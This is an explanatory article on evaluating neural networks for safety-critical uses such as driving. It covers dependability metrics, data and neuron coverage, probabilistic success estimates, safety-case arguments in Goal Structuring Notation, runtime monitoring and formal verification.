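# Checking and monitoring how neural networks generalise in operation: dependability metrics, formal verification and runtime monitors

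## The problem and the three kinds of evidence

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Generalisation is how a trained network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. A network that detects pedestrians in camera images is almost always generalising in use, because it almost never receives the same image twice. Engineers who put such networks into cars, clinics or road tunnels want evidence that generalisation does not lead to undesired behaviour, and they can get it in three ways. Dependability metrics are numbers that describe the data and the network before release. Formal verification uses software to search for a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. A runtime monitor is a program that checks each decision in operation and can raise an alarm.

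Safety engineers have long estimated how often hardware will break at random and tried to design the mistakes out of software, which does not wear out. A neural network can fail even when the hardware is sound and the code is correct. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) traces such failures to building the network from data: training fits a function to examples, and the function can still take unexpected values between examples that the network classifies correctly.

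Henrik Putzer of fortiss, the Bavarian state research institute for software-intensive systems, calls this a third type of malfunction in fortiss' *Artificial intelligence*, an interview from around the end of 2020. Harald Rueß, in the same interview, describes a network trained to steer a car. Its data were unrepresentative, and it had learned only to meander along the median strip, which became a problem when the car had to cross its first bridge. Such a failure can happen even when the code has no errors. Rueß also says that image recognition may be right 95 to 98 per cent of the time, while a safety-critical traffic-sign reader would need well over 99.9999 per cent.

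### How a network turns an input into a decision

A neural network is a chain of functions. A three-layer network computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where x is a list of numbers such as the pixel values of an image. Each layer turns the previous layer's list into a new one, and each neuron in the layer produces one number in the new list. The neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results (usually with a constant) and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation function is ReLU, defined as max(0, z) for a sum z, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −1 and no constant outputs 1.5 for the inputs 2 and 0.5, so it is on. If the inputs are 0.5 and 2, it outputs 0 and is off. An input's activation pattern in a layer is the list of which neurons are on and off for that input.

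Training adjusts a network's weights to make its outputs match the labels, which are the correct answers people have attached to the examples. Developers split their labelled data into three non-overlapping sets. They use the training data to set the weights and the validation data to compare versions during development, and they hold back the test data for a final estimate of how well the network generalises.

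That estimate holds only for inputs resembling the test data. It should apply to the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and other conditions in which the system is supposed to work. But Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that developers often describe this domain incompletely, and the data set ends up being used in its place. If all the pictures show sunny days, the test pictures do too, and an excellent test score doesn't measure how well the system works in snow.

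Ordinary software testing does not close the gap either. Safety standards call for testers to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and to exercise the conditions at the program's branching points. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, explain why neither practice works for neural networks. No particular line of code corresponds to "pedestrian", and the difficulty of testing the branches depends on the activation function. A network that uses the smooth arctangent has no branches, so a single test case satisfies the criterion. With ReLU, every neuron is a branch and the number of combinations doubles with each one, so a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, far too many to test.

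The same paper shows that good training data does not guarantee good behaviour. The fortiss group studied networks that suggest motions for a car on a motorway, using 84 input values that describe the car's own speed, the vehicles around it and the road. If there is a vehicle to the left, the network must not suggest a large velocity to the left. The group trained networks of several sizes on the same data and computed the largest leftward velocity each could suggest in that situation. The maximum was 0.47 metres per second for one network and 2.11 for another. The safety property could not be guaranteed for every network, even though the training data contained no example of the dangerous manoeuvre. Because the networks shared the same training data, inspecting it could not have shown which of them would meet the property.

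### Wrong decisions, unfamiliar inputs and the confidence score

Many systems can check themselves in operation by measuring the quantity that matters. A perception network can't check its output this way, because its job is to find out whether, for example, a pedestrian is there, and it has no separate measurement to compare with. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan distinguish two undesired situations. In the first, the output is wrong because the network misses an object, reports one that does not exist, mistakes a pedestrian for a car or gets the size wrong. In the second, the input is unlike the training data, such as random noise where a road scene should be. This is usually called an out-of-distribution input.

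Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs only partly overlap. A network can guess correctly on an image unlike anything in its training data and still be wrong about an ordinary one. Nobody supplies the right answer during operation, so engineers have to detect errors indirectly. They can compare the output with another sensor, apply physical knowledge, check whether successive results agree over time, or look at what happens inside the network.

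A classifier (a network that assigns each input to one of several classes) already attaches a confidence score to its answer, but this score cannot show that none of the classes fits. The last layer produces one raw score per class. The softmax function then raises the number e to each raw score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 give the leading class a confidence of about 0.79, and doubling them to 4, 0 and 0 gives 0.96. The confidence depends only on the gaps between raw scores, whatever produced those gaps.

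Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tested them on 10,000 images of clothing. Confidence should have been low because none of the images showed a digit, but around 4,000 of them received a confidence of 0.95 or more.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason to expect overconfidence in ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input moving in a straight line from the origin therefore eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there each raw score changes at a constant rate, the fastest-growing one pulls away from the rest, and softmax turns the widening gap into a confidence that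 approaches 1. The proof needs only that no two classes have identical linear parts in such a region, and it is hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so cannot go to infinity. In practice the confidence score is more useful than the theorem might suggest. Hein and colleagues' digit network had an average confidence of 0.654 on clothing and 0.991 on digits, and a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the digits let through only 12 per cent of the clothing. The score worked much less well for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, where a threshold set in the same way let through 78 per cent of pictures of house numbers. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan also report that dividing their own digit network's raw scores by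 3 before applying softmax, which flattens the output, allowed a threshold to filter out much of the clothing. They add that clothing alone is a poor sample of everything that is not a digit.

The problem persists in newer work. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, measured an average confidence of 84 per cent on images of house numbers for a standard network trained on CIFAR-10. They reduced this to 13 per cent by training the network to be unsure about artificial in-between images, but its error rate on ordinary test images rose from 5.8 to 7.5 per cent.

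Confidence still helps to find doubtful cases among familiar inputs, but it is least trustworthy when the input is unfamiliar or somebody has tampered with it. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared it with a consistency check, which tests whether a prediction survives small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. Across 201 evaluations, confidence was on average better at picking out wrong decisions on clean data in every family of models. The consistency check was better at telling deliberately manipulated images from clean ones. It scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while confidence scored 0.37, which is worse than guessing.

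### Where the combined approach came from

The 2017 motorway study began a line of work at fortiss, in projects with the carmaker Audi and the Japanese automotive supplier DENSO. It proposed three changes to established certification practice: relate individual neurons to recognisable features, replace branch-counting tests with formal analysis, and treat the data as a new kind of specification that itself needs validating. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018), which has a co-author from DENSO, set out metrics for four attributes: robustness, interpretability, completeness and correctness. Methods for proof and monitoring appeared around the same time, and the group combined them with the metrics in an open-source toolbox, the nn-dependability-kit. The paper describing the toolbox dates from 2018, and fortiss lists the conference version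 under November 2019.

The toolbox is a set of Python packages for computing metrics, generating test cases that would improve those metrics, verifying networks and monitoring them in operation. Its repository page, *nn-dependability-kit*, has worked examples on traffic signs, handwritten digits and the selection of a vehicle to follow. The repository is licensed under AGPL version 3. The page describes the toolbox as a research tool. The equation solver that comes with it and the backup solver may both crash on some problems, and the page strongly advises industrial users to install a commercial solver. fortiss' *Open source toolbox to support safety engineering of neural networks* mentions applications in autonomous driving, medical image classification and space navigation.

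It is hard to tell whether anyone still maintains the code. Ecosyste.ms' *nn-dependability-kit*, an entry in an index of open-source projects, dates from when the repository was almost six years old and shows 33 stars, 25 open issues and no new code for over a year. The index's data were about a year old by then, so they would have missed any later activity. Prospective users should probably treat the kit as a reference implementation of the ideas and expect to maintain it themselves.

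### The safety argument

A safety case built on metrics, proofs and alarms has to state what each is evidence for. The toolkit's makers did this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing arguments that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a goal is a claim, a strategy describes how smaller claims support a larger one, and a solution refers to an item of evidence. An assumption is a statement deliberately left unsupported.

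The top goal in the toolkit's diagram is that the network functions correctly, assuming that the software and hardware have no faults. The strategy is to argue for correctness in each of four phases of the product's life.

| Phase | What has to hold | Evidence the toolkit offers |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | The labels are correct, and the data cover all operating scenarios | The share of combinations of conditions that the data contain, with suggestions for new cases |
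| Training and validation | The network is right often enough, including in each operating scenario, and engineers understand its decisions | For image networks: whether the decision rests on the right part of the picture, and how sensitive it is to covering part of the object |
| Testing and generalisation | The network copes with known disturbances such as haze, and obeys whatever rules engineers can state formally | Ordinary performance measures, the loss of confidence under disturbance, formal verification |
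| Operation | Each decision has a precedent in the training data | An alarm when an activation pattern is new |

Cheng and colleagues say that the diagram may be incomplete and is a basis for extension. The working group behind the GSN notation says that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The drawing shows critics which parts they can challenge, most obviously the assumptions. For example, the argument assumes that conventional safety engineering will handle hardware faults, which can change a network's predictions. That assumption is reasonable as long as someone actually handles them.

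Formal verification also rests on the assumption that engineers can state their knowledge of the domain formally, which has failed in practice. In *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020) applied the kit to two products under development, one that classifies retinal photographs for signs of diabetic eye disease and one that detects pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. They did not attempt a proof for either product. Verification needs a risk property, which is a formal description of outputs that must never occur, and the developers did not understand the networks' internal features well enough to write one. Sahu, Vállez and colleagues also left out the scenario metric, for the retinal product because the images had few labels and for the tunnel product because conditions in a tunnel hardly vary. They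 left the monitor out of the tunnel product because human operators were already cross-checking. The retinal product therefore relied on metrics and a monitor and the tunnel product on metrics alone, so the full argument was not tested.

In the retinal project, a few images had activation patterns with no match in the training data, yet the network classified them with a confidence of 92 per cent or more. These classifications may still have been correct, but a doctor who saw only the score would have had no hint that the images were unusual.

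More recent frameworks use the same notation but try to keep the argument up to date while the system operates. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, or AMLAS, supplies a process and reusable argument patterns for learned components, and *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) draws on such patterns for the object detector of an automated parking system. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes machine-readable links between GSN elements, formal analyses and runtime monitors. When something in operation contradicts a design assumption, engineers can use these links to see which claim has lost its support and repeat only the affected verification.

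### What each kind of evidence can settle

An example from the toolkit paper shows why engineers would want all three kinds of evidence. Adaptive cruise control must choose which car ahead to follow. A network receives the lane position and up to ten numbered slots, each of which is empty or contains the outline of a detected vehicle. It outputs a slot number or "no target". If the camera has detected eight vehicles, an output of nine or ten must be wrong.

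Only metrics on the data can reveal before release that the developers collected no scenes with heavy traffic on a wet bend. A proof about the finished network would not reveal the omission, and a monitor could detect it only once a customer's car was on such a bend. Metrics can also guide the work while collecting more data is still cheap. But they describe only the examples collected and the tests run, and the motorway networks showed how differently networks trained on the same data can behave.

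Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has collected. The toolkit can prove within seconds that the cruise-control network never chooses an empty slot on any of the inputs the engineers specify, a guarantee that no number of passed tests can give. But the proof covers only the stated property. A network that always followed the wrong one of the eight cars would still pass. To rule that out, someone would have to specify the right car for every traffic scene, and people train networks largely because they cannot write such specifications.

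The monitor needs no such rule, and it is the only one of the three that checks the network on the scene the car is currently facing. It can detect when the network is reaching a decision in a way unlike any seen in training, which is a reason to slow down or hand over to the driver. But it doesn't check whether the decision is correct, so it raises no alarm when a mistake resembles a training example.

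## Measuring the data and the network before release

Developers have to collect images of rain before a network can handle it. Driving as many kilometres as possible is an unreliable way to get them, because most kilometres look alike and the total distance doesn't show which conditions are missing. Dependability metrics identify specific gaps. Some can be computed from the data alone, and the rest also require the trained network.

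### Which conditions the data contain

In the toolkit paper, Cheng and colleagues describe a set of motorway pictures by five attributes: weather (cloudy, rainy, sunny), time (day, night), lane (inner, outer), road shape (straight, left bend, right bend) and surface (dry, wet). A scenario is one choice of value for each attribute, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 scenarios. Six photographs of one spot near Munich cover six of them, or 8.3 per cent.

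Collecting 72 pictures would be easy, but the number of scenarios multiplies with every new attribute. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) consider 20 attributes with three values each, which give about 3.5 billion scenarios. They therefore use a weaker requirement, called k-projection coverage. Engineers pick a small number k, list every possible combination of values for any k attributes, and measure the share of these combinations that appears in the data. With k = 2, the combinations are pairs such as "rainy and night" or "wet and left bend", and the 20 attributes give only 1,710 of them.

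The five motorway attributes can be matched up in ten ways, and adding up the pairs of values gives 6 + 6 + 9 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 6 = 57. Every picture contains ten of these pairs. The six photographs still cover only 32 of the 57, or 56 per cent, because many of their pairs repeat. The toolkit suggests taking the next picture on a cloudy night, in the inner lane, on a dry right-hand bend. That picture would add seven new pairs and raise coverage to 39/57, and no other picture would add more. (Readers who check such sums in the 2018 papers will meet two slips. The 20 attributes have 30,780 triples, not 10,260, and a small example in the metrics paper once has the denominator 2 + 6 + 6 where 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 is right.)

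To find the best next picture, the toolkit solves a 0-1 integer programme, an optimisation problem in which every unknown is either 0 or 1. Each attribute value has an unknown, and exactly one unknown per attribute must equal 1. Each pair of values still missing from the data also has an unknown, p. If a and b are the unknowns for the two values in the pair, the condition 0 ≤ a + b − 2p ≤ 1 forces p to be 1 when a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The solver maximises the sum of the p's.

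Some combinations cannot occur, and engineers exclude them with constraints of the same kind. The inequality sunny + night ≤ 1 stops the solver from proposing a picture of a sunny night. The projection paper's definition also removes impossible pairs from the denominator, which here falls from 57 to 56. Otherwise the score could never reach 100 per cent. But a mistaken constraint can hide a gap in the data. If someone excludes "sunny and wet", forgetting that roads stay wet after a shower, the score no longer counts that combination as missing.

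Engineers can also require more pictures of conditions that matter more. They give each value a weight and multiply the weights to get the number of pictures required for a combination. If rain and night each have a weight of 3, the data set must contain nine pictures of rainy nights before that combination counts as fully covered.

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on a camera-based detector of vehicles ahead, with six attributes and the constraint that a car cannot be in the second lane of a one-lane road. They started with five random pictures. The solver proposed six more, which a driving simulator rendered, and the eleven pictures together contained all 69 possible pairs.

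Eleven pictures is suspiciously few, and covering every pair can take even fewer. Forty yes/no attributes have 3,120 pairs of values and about 1.1 trillion scenarios, but nine pictures can cover every pair. In the first picture, every attribute is "yes". Each attribute is also "yes" in three of the other eight pictures, with a different set of three for each attribute. This is possible because there are 56 ways to choose three pictures out of eight. Any two attributes are then both "yes" in the first picture, each is "yes" somewhere the other is "no", and both are "no" in at least two pictures. These nine pictures would score 100 per cent for pair coverage, although nobody would test a pedestrian detector on so few.

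A full score shows little more than that the data contains every pair of listed conditions. The data may still have no example of a failure that needs three conditions at once, or of a condition missing from the list. If the score is low, engineers collect or render the pictures that the solver proposes. They can check triples of conditions or raise the weights once the score is full.

### Which neurons the data switch on

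The same counting works on the inside of a trained network. In the metrics paper, Cheng and colleagues treat a ReLU neuron near the output as a feature detector that is on when its feature is present. Combinations of neurons in a layer then act as scenarios that nobody had to name. Neuron k-activation coverage takes every group of k neurons in one layer and counts how many of their on/off combinations the data produce:

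coverage = combinations that occur / (C(c, k) × 2ᵏ)

Here c is the number of neurons in the layer and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. In a layer of three neurons, suppose one picture gives the activation pattern 110 and another gives 011. With k = 2 there are 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, and the two pictures produce two of the four combinations for each pair of neurons, so coverage is 6/12. A layer of 256 neurons has far too many whole patterns to test, but only 130,560 combinations for k = 2.

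Neuron combinations are harder to work with than weather conditions because there is no list of impossible ones. Two neurons that respond to the same edge may always be on or off together, in which case 100 per cent coverage is impossible and the highest achievable score is unknown. Engineers can photograph a cloudy night if the solver proposes one, but they can't go out and photograph "neuron 17 on and neuron 203 off". To raise the score, they have to generate or search for inputs that produce the missing combinations.

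The metrics paper also measures how much the number of active neurons varies within a single scenario. Similar pictures should switch on a similar number of neurons. Engineers sort the pictures of one scenario into groups by that number, find the largest group, and compute the share of pictures that fall neither in it nor in a neighbouring group. Suppose 100 pictures of dry, sunny, straight road give these counts in a layer of 50 neurons:

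| Active neurons | 0–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 4 | 16 | 60 | 12 | 8 |

The middle group is the largest, and the 4 and 8 pictures in the end groups bring the metric to 12 per cent. A low value is good but only weak evidence that the network processes the pictures alike, because two pictures can switch on the same number of neurons without sharing any. When the value is high, engineers should look at the outlying pictures. They may find wrong labels, or a scenario that combines two different situations and needs another attribute.

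### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Neuron coverage, which predates the toolkit, was originally defined as the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input drives above a chosen threshold. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *DeepXplore* as a counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. They compared the two on ten random inputs per network and concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure of how thorough a test is. Researchers have argued ever since about whether tests with higher neuron coverage find more faults, and most of the evidence now suggests that they don't.

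In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested neuron coverage and criteria derived from it on transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. They altered 5,000 texts that a model had handled correctly. Some small changes, such as "How" to "Htow", left the answer unchanged, while others, such as "medicine" to "medicwne", made it wrong. If coverage responded to faults, the harmful changes should have added much more of it than the harmless ones, but they added only 0.32 per cent more. In models of the Llama type, one criterion, which counts neurons whose output falls outside the range seen in training, rose by 0.216 with harmless changes and 0.221 with harmful ones.

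The same study contains the best recent evidence in favour of coverage. The criteria gave varied collections of text higher scores than repetitive ones in 26 of 33 configurations, and gave collections with more classes higher scores in 30 of 33. Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a program that randomly alters texts in search of failures. In 10,000 attempts, the program produced 1,589 failures without guidance, 1,604 with plain neuron coverage alone, and 2,045 with three criteria combined. The 15 extra failures with plain neuron coverage could easily be due to chance.

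Both halves of this result call for caution. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that coverage and fault-finding power are different things. A test set made only of inputs that break the network can find many faults while exercising little of its ordinary behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the two to rise together. On that view, a small gap between harmless and harmful alterations is only weak evidence against coverage.

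But their criticism also weakens the favourable result on variety. Ren and colleagues assumed, following a 2023 paper by Yuan and colleagues, that a collection of many altered copies of a few texts is less varied than the original. Kim and colleagues tested this assumption on photographs, using neuron activations to measure variety, and found that noisy copies of just 100 random pictures kept most of the variety of the full set. The order used to judge the 26 rankings correct may therefore sometimes be wrong.

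Kim and colleagues mainly criticised the criterion that Yuan's group had proposed as an improvement. It drops the threshold and adds up the variances and covariances of the neurons' outputs, so a new test can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still included. Yuan's group responded by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test pictures 20 times and got scores that differed by up to 10.42 per cent. Counting on/off combinations avoids the problem because a new picture can never reduce the number of filled cells.

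Older results agree with Ren's. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 empirical studies. One from 2019 found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and errors on natural inputs. A 2024 study kept the size of the test sets fixed and varied the share of deliberately manipulated inputs. Neuron-based criteria did not track the number of errors, though some rose with the number of classes in the set. Surprise coverage, which measures how far a test input's neuron values lie from those of the training data, did track the number of errors. Runtime monitors are based on a similar idea.

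Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether inputs that raise neuron coverage make better training data. Using four data sets and nine models, they retrained the models either on test inputs that had raised coverage or on inputs that had not, and found no significant difference in quality. Attacks that use the network's gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels most increases its error, also found more failures than the coverage-guided search. However, the two methods found different failures, and retraining on the failures from one did not repair those from the other. This is a reason to keep coverage-guided search as one tool among several, even if its coverage score means little.

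The coverage score also depends heavily on the threshold and the network. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 test images of digits covered between 57.7 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in each of three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100 per cent, and adds that unusual failures remain even at that level. In Ren's experiments, the same texts covered 97 per cent of Llama-2's neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 37 per cent at 0.75.

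The fortiss group's own metrics paper warns that a single neuron usually has little to do with the network's final answer, which is one reason for counting pairs or triples of neurons. Neither Ren nor Yang tested the pairwise version, so it is largely unknown whether these objections apply to it. For now, engineers can reasonably use neuron coverage to choose a varied sample when labelling is expensive, or to help guide a search for failures. They should not use a high score in a safety case as evidence that few faults remain.

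### How much small disturbances hurt

Perturbation loss measures what happens to the network's score for the right answer when something degrades the picture. Engineers choose a list of disturbances T₁ to Tₙ, such as haze, snow, rotation or noise, and a maximum strength ε. For each input they apply every disturbance, keep the worst change, and then average over all the inputs:

perturbation loss = (1/|In|) × Σ minᵢ [NN(Tᵢ(x, ε)) − NN(x)]

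Here In is the set of test inputs, the sum runs over every x in it, and NN(x) is the score for the right answer. The minimum is the most negative change in that score. In one example, Cheng and colleagues apply three disturbances to a picture of a car. The worst, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. It lowers the score for "car" from 0.91 to 0.69, so this picture contributes −0.22 to the sum.

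In the toolkit paper, Cheng and colleagues tested a traffic-sign network by applying seven disturbances to a picture of an "end of no overtaking" sign. Random noise lowered the network's score from 100 to 16.6 per cent and changed its answer. Over the whole data set, the network barely reacted to haze and fog but was weak against snow and the gradient method. This breakdown by disturbance is more useful than the overall average because engineers can use it to choose which pictures to add to the training data. They can also switch to a training method with a proven bound on the effect of small changes.

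An average can hide a large drop on a single picture. If 99 pictures lose nothing and one loses 0.9, the average change is −0.009, so engineers also need to look at the maximum drop, which the toolkit reports.

The metric also relies on the confidence score, which can change even when the network's decisions don't. Suppose a disturbance changes a classifier's raw scores from 2, 0, 0 to 1, 0, 0. After softmax, its confidence falls from 0.79 to 0.58. Multiplying all the raw scores by three changes none of the network's decisions, but the confidence now falls only from 0.995 to 0.91, so the network looks more than twice as robust. It is safer to also count how many answers change.

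A loss near zero shows robustness only to the listed disturbances at the chosen strength. Yang found that retraining against one kind of attack leaves failures of another kind in place, which is a good reason to vary the list. Covering every possible disturbance up to a given strength requires a proof rather than a test.

### Where in the picture the decision comes from

A network can give the right answer for a bad reason. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the network may learn to detect grass instead of cows. Two metrics check for this by covering parts of the picture. Both need pictures labelled with each object's exact outline.

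The method in the metrics paper slides a small patch across the picture and records the network's score for the correct class at every position. A position is "hot" if the score there falls below a chosen threshold, which means that the network relied on what the patch covered. In the paper's example, a pedestrian takes up 30 positions, and five of the nine hot positions lie on the pedestrian.

Interpretation precision is the share of hot positions that lie on the object, in this case 5/9. Occlusion sensitivity is the share of the object that is hot, in this case 5/30. High precision is good because the decision then rests mostly on the object. Low sensitivity is good because the network can still recognise the object when a small part of it is hidden.

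Engineers have to read occlusion sensitivity and precision together. A network that detected pedestrians only from the pavement behind them might have nine hot positions and none on the person. Its occlusion sensitivity would be 0/30, which looks perfect, and only its precision of 0/9 would reveal the problem. In a real street scene in the same paper, the network identified a red car mostly from the car itself, but many of the hot positions for a person in front of the car were not on the person.

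If precision is low, engineers add pictures of the object in other surroundings. If sensitivity is high, they add pictures in which the object is partly hidden, and check whether the network relies too much on one part of it. For example, a network that recognises dogs only by their heads will miss a dog whose head is behind a signpost.

A network can score well on both metrics and still rely on the wrong feature if that feature is on the object, such as a high-visibility jacket that every roadworker in the data wears. The scores also depend on the patch size and the threshold, so engineers should fix these two settings before comparing networks.

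### Which mistakes matter most

Accuracy gives every mistake the same importance. A car that overlooks a pedestrian has made a much worse mistake than one that takes a pedestrian for a vehicle, since it would probably brake for either. Cheng and colleagues therefore weight each kind of confusion by its severity, with more plus signs for greater danger:

| What is really there | Network outputs "pedestrian" | Network outputs "vehicle" | Network outputs "background" |
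|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | correct | ++ | ++++ |
| Vehicle | + | correct | +++ |
| Background | + | + | correct |

Calculating a score requires converting the plus signs into numerical weights. Two networks that each make ten errors on 1,000 test pictures both have an accuracy of 99 per cent. But if each plus sign counts as one point, a network that misses ten pedestrians scores 40, while one that reports ten pedestrians who are not there scores 10.

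The weights are debatable judgements. Braking hard for an imaginary pedestrian gets a single plus in the table, but on a motorway with a lorry close behind it could kill someone. A low weighted score shows that serious mistakes were rare in the test data under the chosen weights. If the score is too high, engineers can collect more examples of the dangerous confusion or change the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, so that it penalises overlooking a pedestrian more heavily.

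### From test results to a probability of success

Unlike the metrics so far, test accuracy estimates how often the network will be right in service, but only if the mix of conditions there matches the test set's. Suppose a detector succeeds on 95 per cent of daytime pictures and 70 per cent of night-time ones. If the test set is 90 per cent day and 10 per cent night, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 per cent. A delivery company that drives half its hours at night would get 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5 per cent from the same network.

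O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, turn this calculation into a general method. They divide the possible conditions into regions r₁ to r_D, measure the success rate in each, and weight it by the probability of meeting that region in operation:

probability of success ≈ Σ p(r_d) × (successes in r_d / tests in r_d)

They apply the same formula to two kinds of failure. In a task failure, the system does not finish its job and hurts nobody. In a harmful failure, it breaks a safety rule, whether or not it finishes the job. The probabilities of success, task failure and harmful failure add up to 1.

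Their test case was a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. They ran 100,000 simulations with evenly spread obstacle speeds, starting times and goal distances. The network succeeded in 90.35 per cent, failed harmlessly in 4.18 per cent and hit the obstacle in 5.47 per cent. They then split each of the three conditions into ten intervals, which gave 1,000 regions, and predicted the results for four new mixes of conditions. Fresh simulations came within 2 per cent of the predictions. The predictions were less accurate when the new conditions followed a bell curve, because a single success rate describes a region only crudely when conditions cluster in one part of it.

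The method is much harder to apply to a road than to this robot, because it needs at least one test in every region and the number of regions grows as quickly as the number of scenarios did. For example, ten intervals for each of six conditions make a million regions. Pair coverage doesn't help much, because the formula needs whole scenarios. The method also assumes that the success rate inside a region is the same in testing and in operation, but "night" could mean a lit city street in the test data and an unlit country road for the customer. O'Brien and colleagues assume that the listed conditions completely determine the outcome, and say that this does not hold for images, because countless different pictures fit the same description.

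Re-weighting also gives sparse data more influence on the estimate. If the detector's test set had 900 day pictures and 100 night pictures, the usual 95 per cent margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points for the original mix. For the delivery company's mix, it would be about 4.5 points, because half the estimate now depends on only 100 pictures. Testing on more night pictures would reduce this margin.

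Reliability engineers call a list of operating conditions with their probabilities an operational profile. If they draw test inputs at random from the right profile, they can count failures without re-weighting them, but they need a very large number of tests. Harald Rueß said that a traffic-sign reader would need a success rate above 99.9999 per cent. A network with exactly that rate has a probability of 0.999999ⁿ of passing n independent tests in a row, which falls to 5 per cent only when n reaches about three million. Engineers would therefore need about three million consecutive successes to claim that rate with 95 per cent confidence. Three million successive video frames would not be enough, because they are far from independent. If the engineers retrain the network after a failure, the earlier successes no longer count, because they came from a different network.

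A favourable estimate thus supports a claim about average performance under a stated profile, with a precision that depends on the number of tests. An unfavourable estimate can be more useful, because the results for each region show where the network performs badly. Engineers can then retrain the network for those conditions, keep the product from operating in them, or constrain the network with a simple rule.

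All the robot's collisions had happened when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away, so O'Brien and colleagues chose a safety rule that capped the goal distance given to the network at half an inch less than that. In 100,000 new simulations, harmful failures fell from 5.47 to 0.007 per cent. Success rose to 95.19 per cent, because the robot now waited for the obstacle to pass and then usually went on to reach the real goal. The rise in success was a surprise, and they do not expect safety rules to improve success in general.

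## Stating an undesired behaviour and proving it cannot occur

With its safety rule, the robot still collided about seven times in 100,000 simulations. To rule out such failures, engineers need a proof, which they try to find with a program called a verifier.

### The verification question

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) defines a verification query by a network f, a set P of inputs and a set Q of outputs. The question is whether P contains an input x for which f(x) lies in Q. Such an input is a counterexample. Q usually describes undesired behaviour, so it is the risk property. If no counterexample exists, the undesired behaviour cannot occur for any input in P.

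In Cheng and colleagues' toolkit, engineers describe P by a minimum and a maximum for every input, plus linear constraints. For the cruise-control network with eight detected vehicles, the constraints fix slots 9 and 10 as empty. The risk property is that the network selects slot 9 or 10. It selects slot 9 when that slot's score is at least as high as the scores of the nine other slots and of "no target", which gives ten linear inequalities. The condition for slot 10 requires another ten. The eight vehicles can be anywhere within the bounds, so a proof also covers physically impossible arrangements, such as eight cars in the same place.

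The motorway network must not suggest a large velocity towards a lane where another vehicle is driving. The abstract of the 2017 study gives this rule for the right lane, but the experiment tested it for the left. The network outputs a probability distribution over motions, so Cheng and colleagues had to define "suggest", and they did so by putting a limit on the mean. If that is the mean of the whole distribution, a network that gave equal probability to a hard left and a hard right would pass, because the two would cancel out.

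### Bounding the output

The simplest way to reason about a set of inputs is interval propagation. The verifier works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take, one layer at a time. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose y must never exceed 1.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding these intervals puts y between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the property. The property is still true, because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which is at most 1. The interval bound is too loose because it doesn't account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ are never both positive.

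The box formed by these intervals is an abstraction, a simple set that contains every possible value and perhaps some impossible ones. Reasoning with abstractions is sound, meaning that anything it proves is true, but it is not complete, because it can fail to prove something true.

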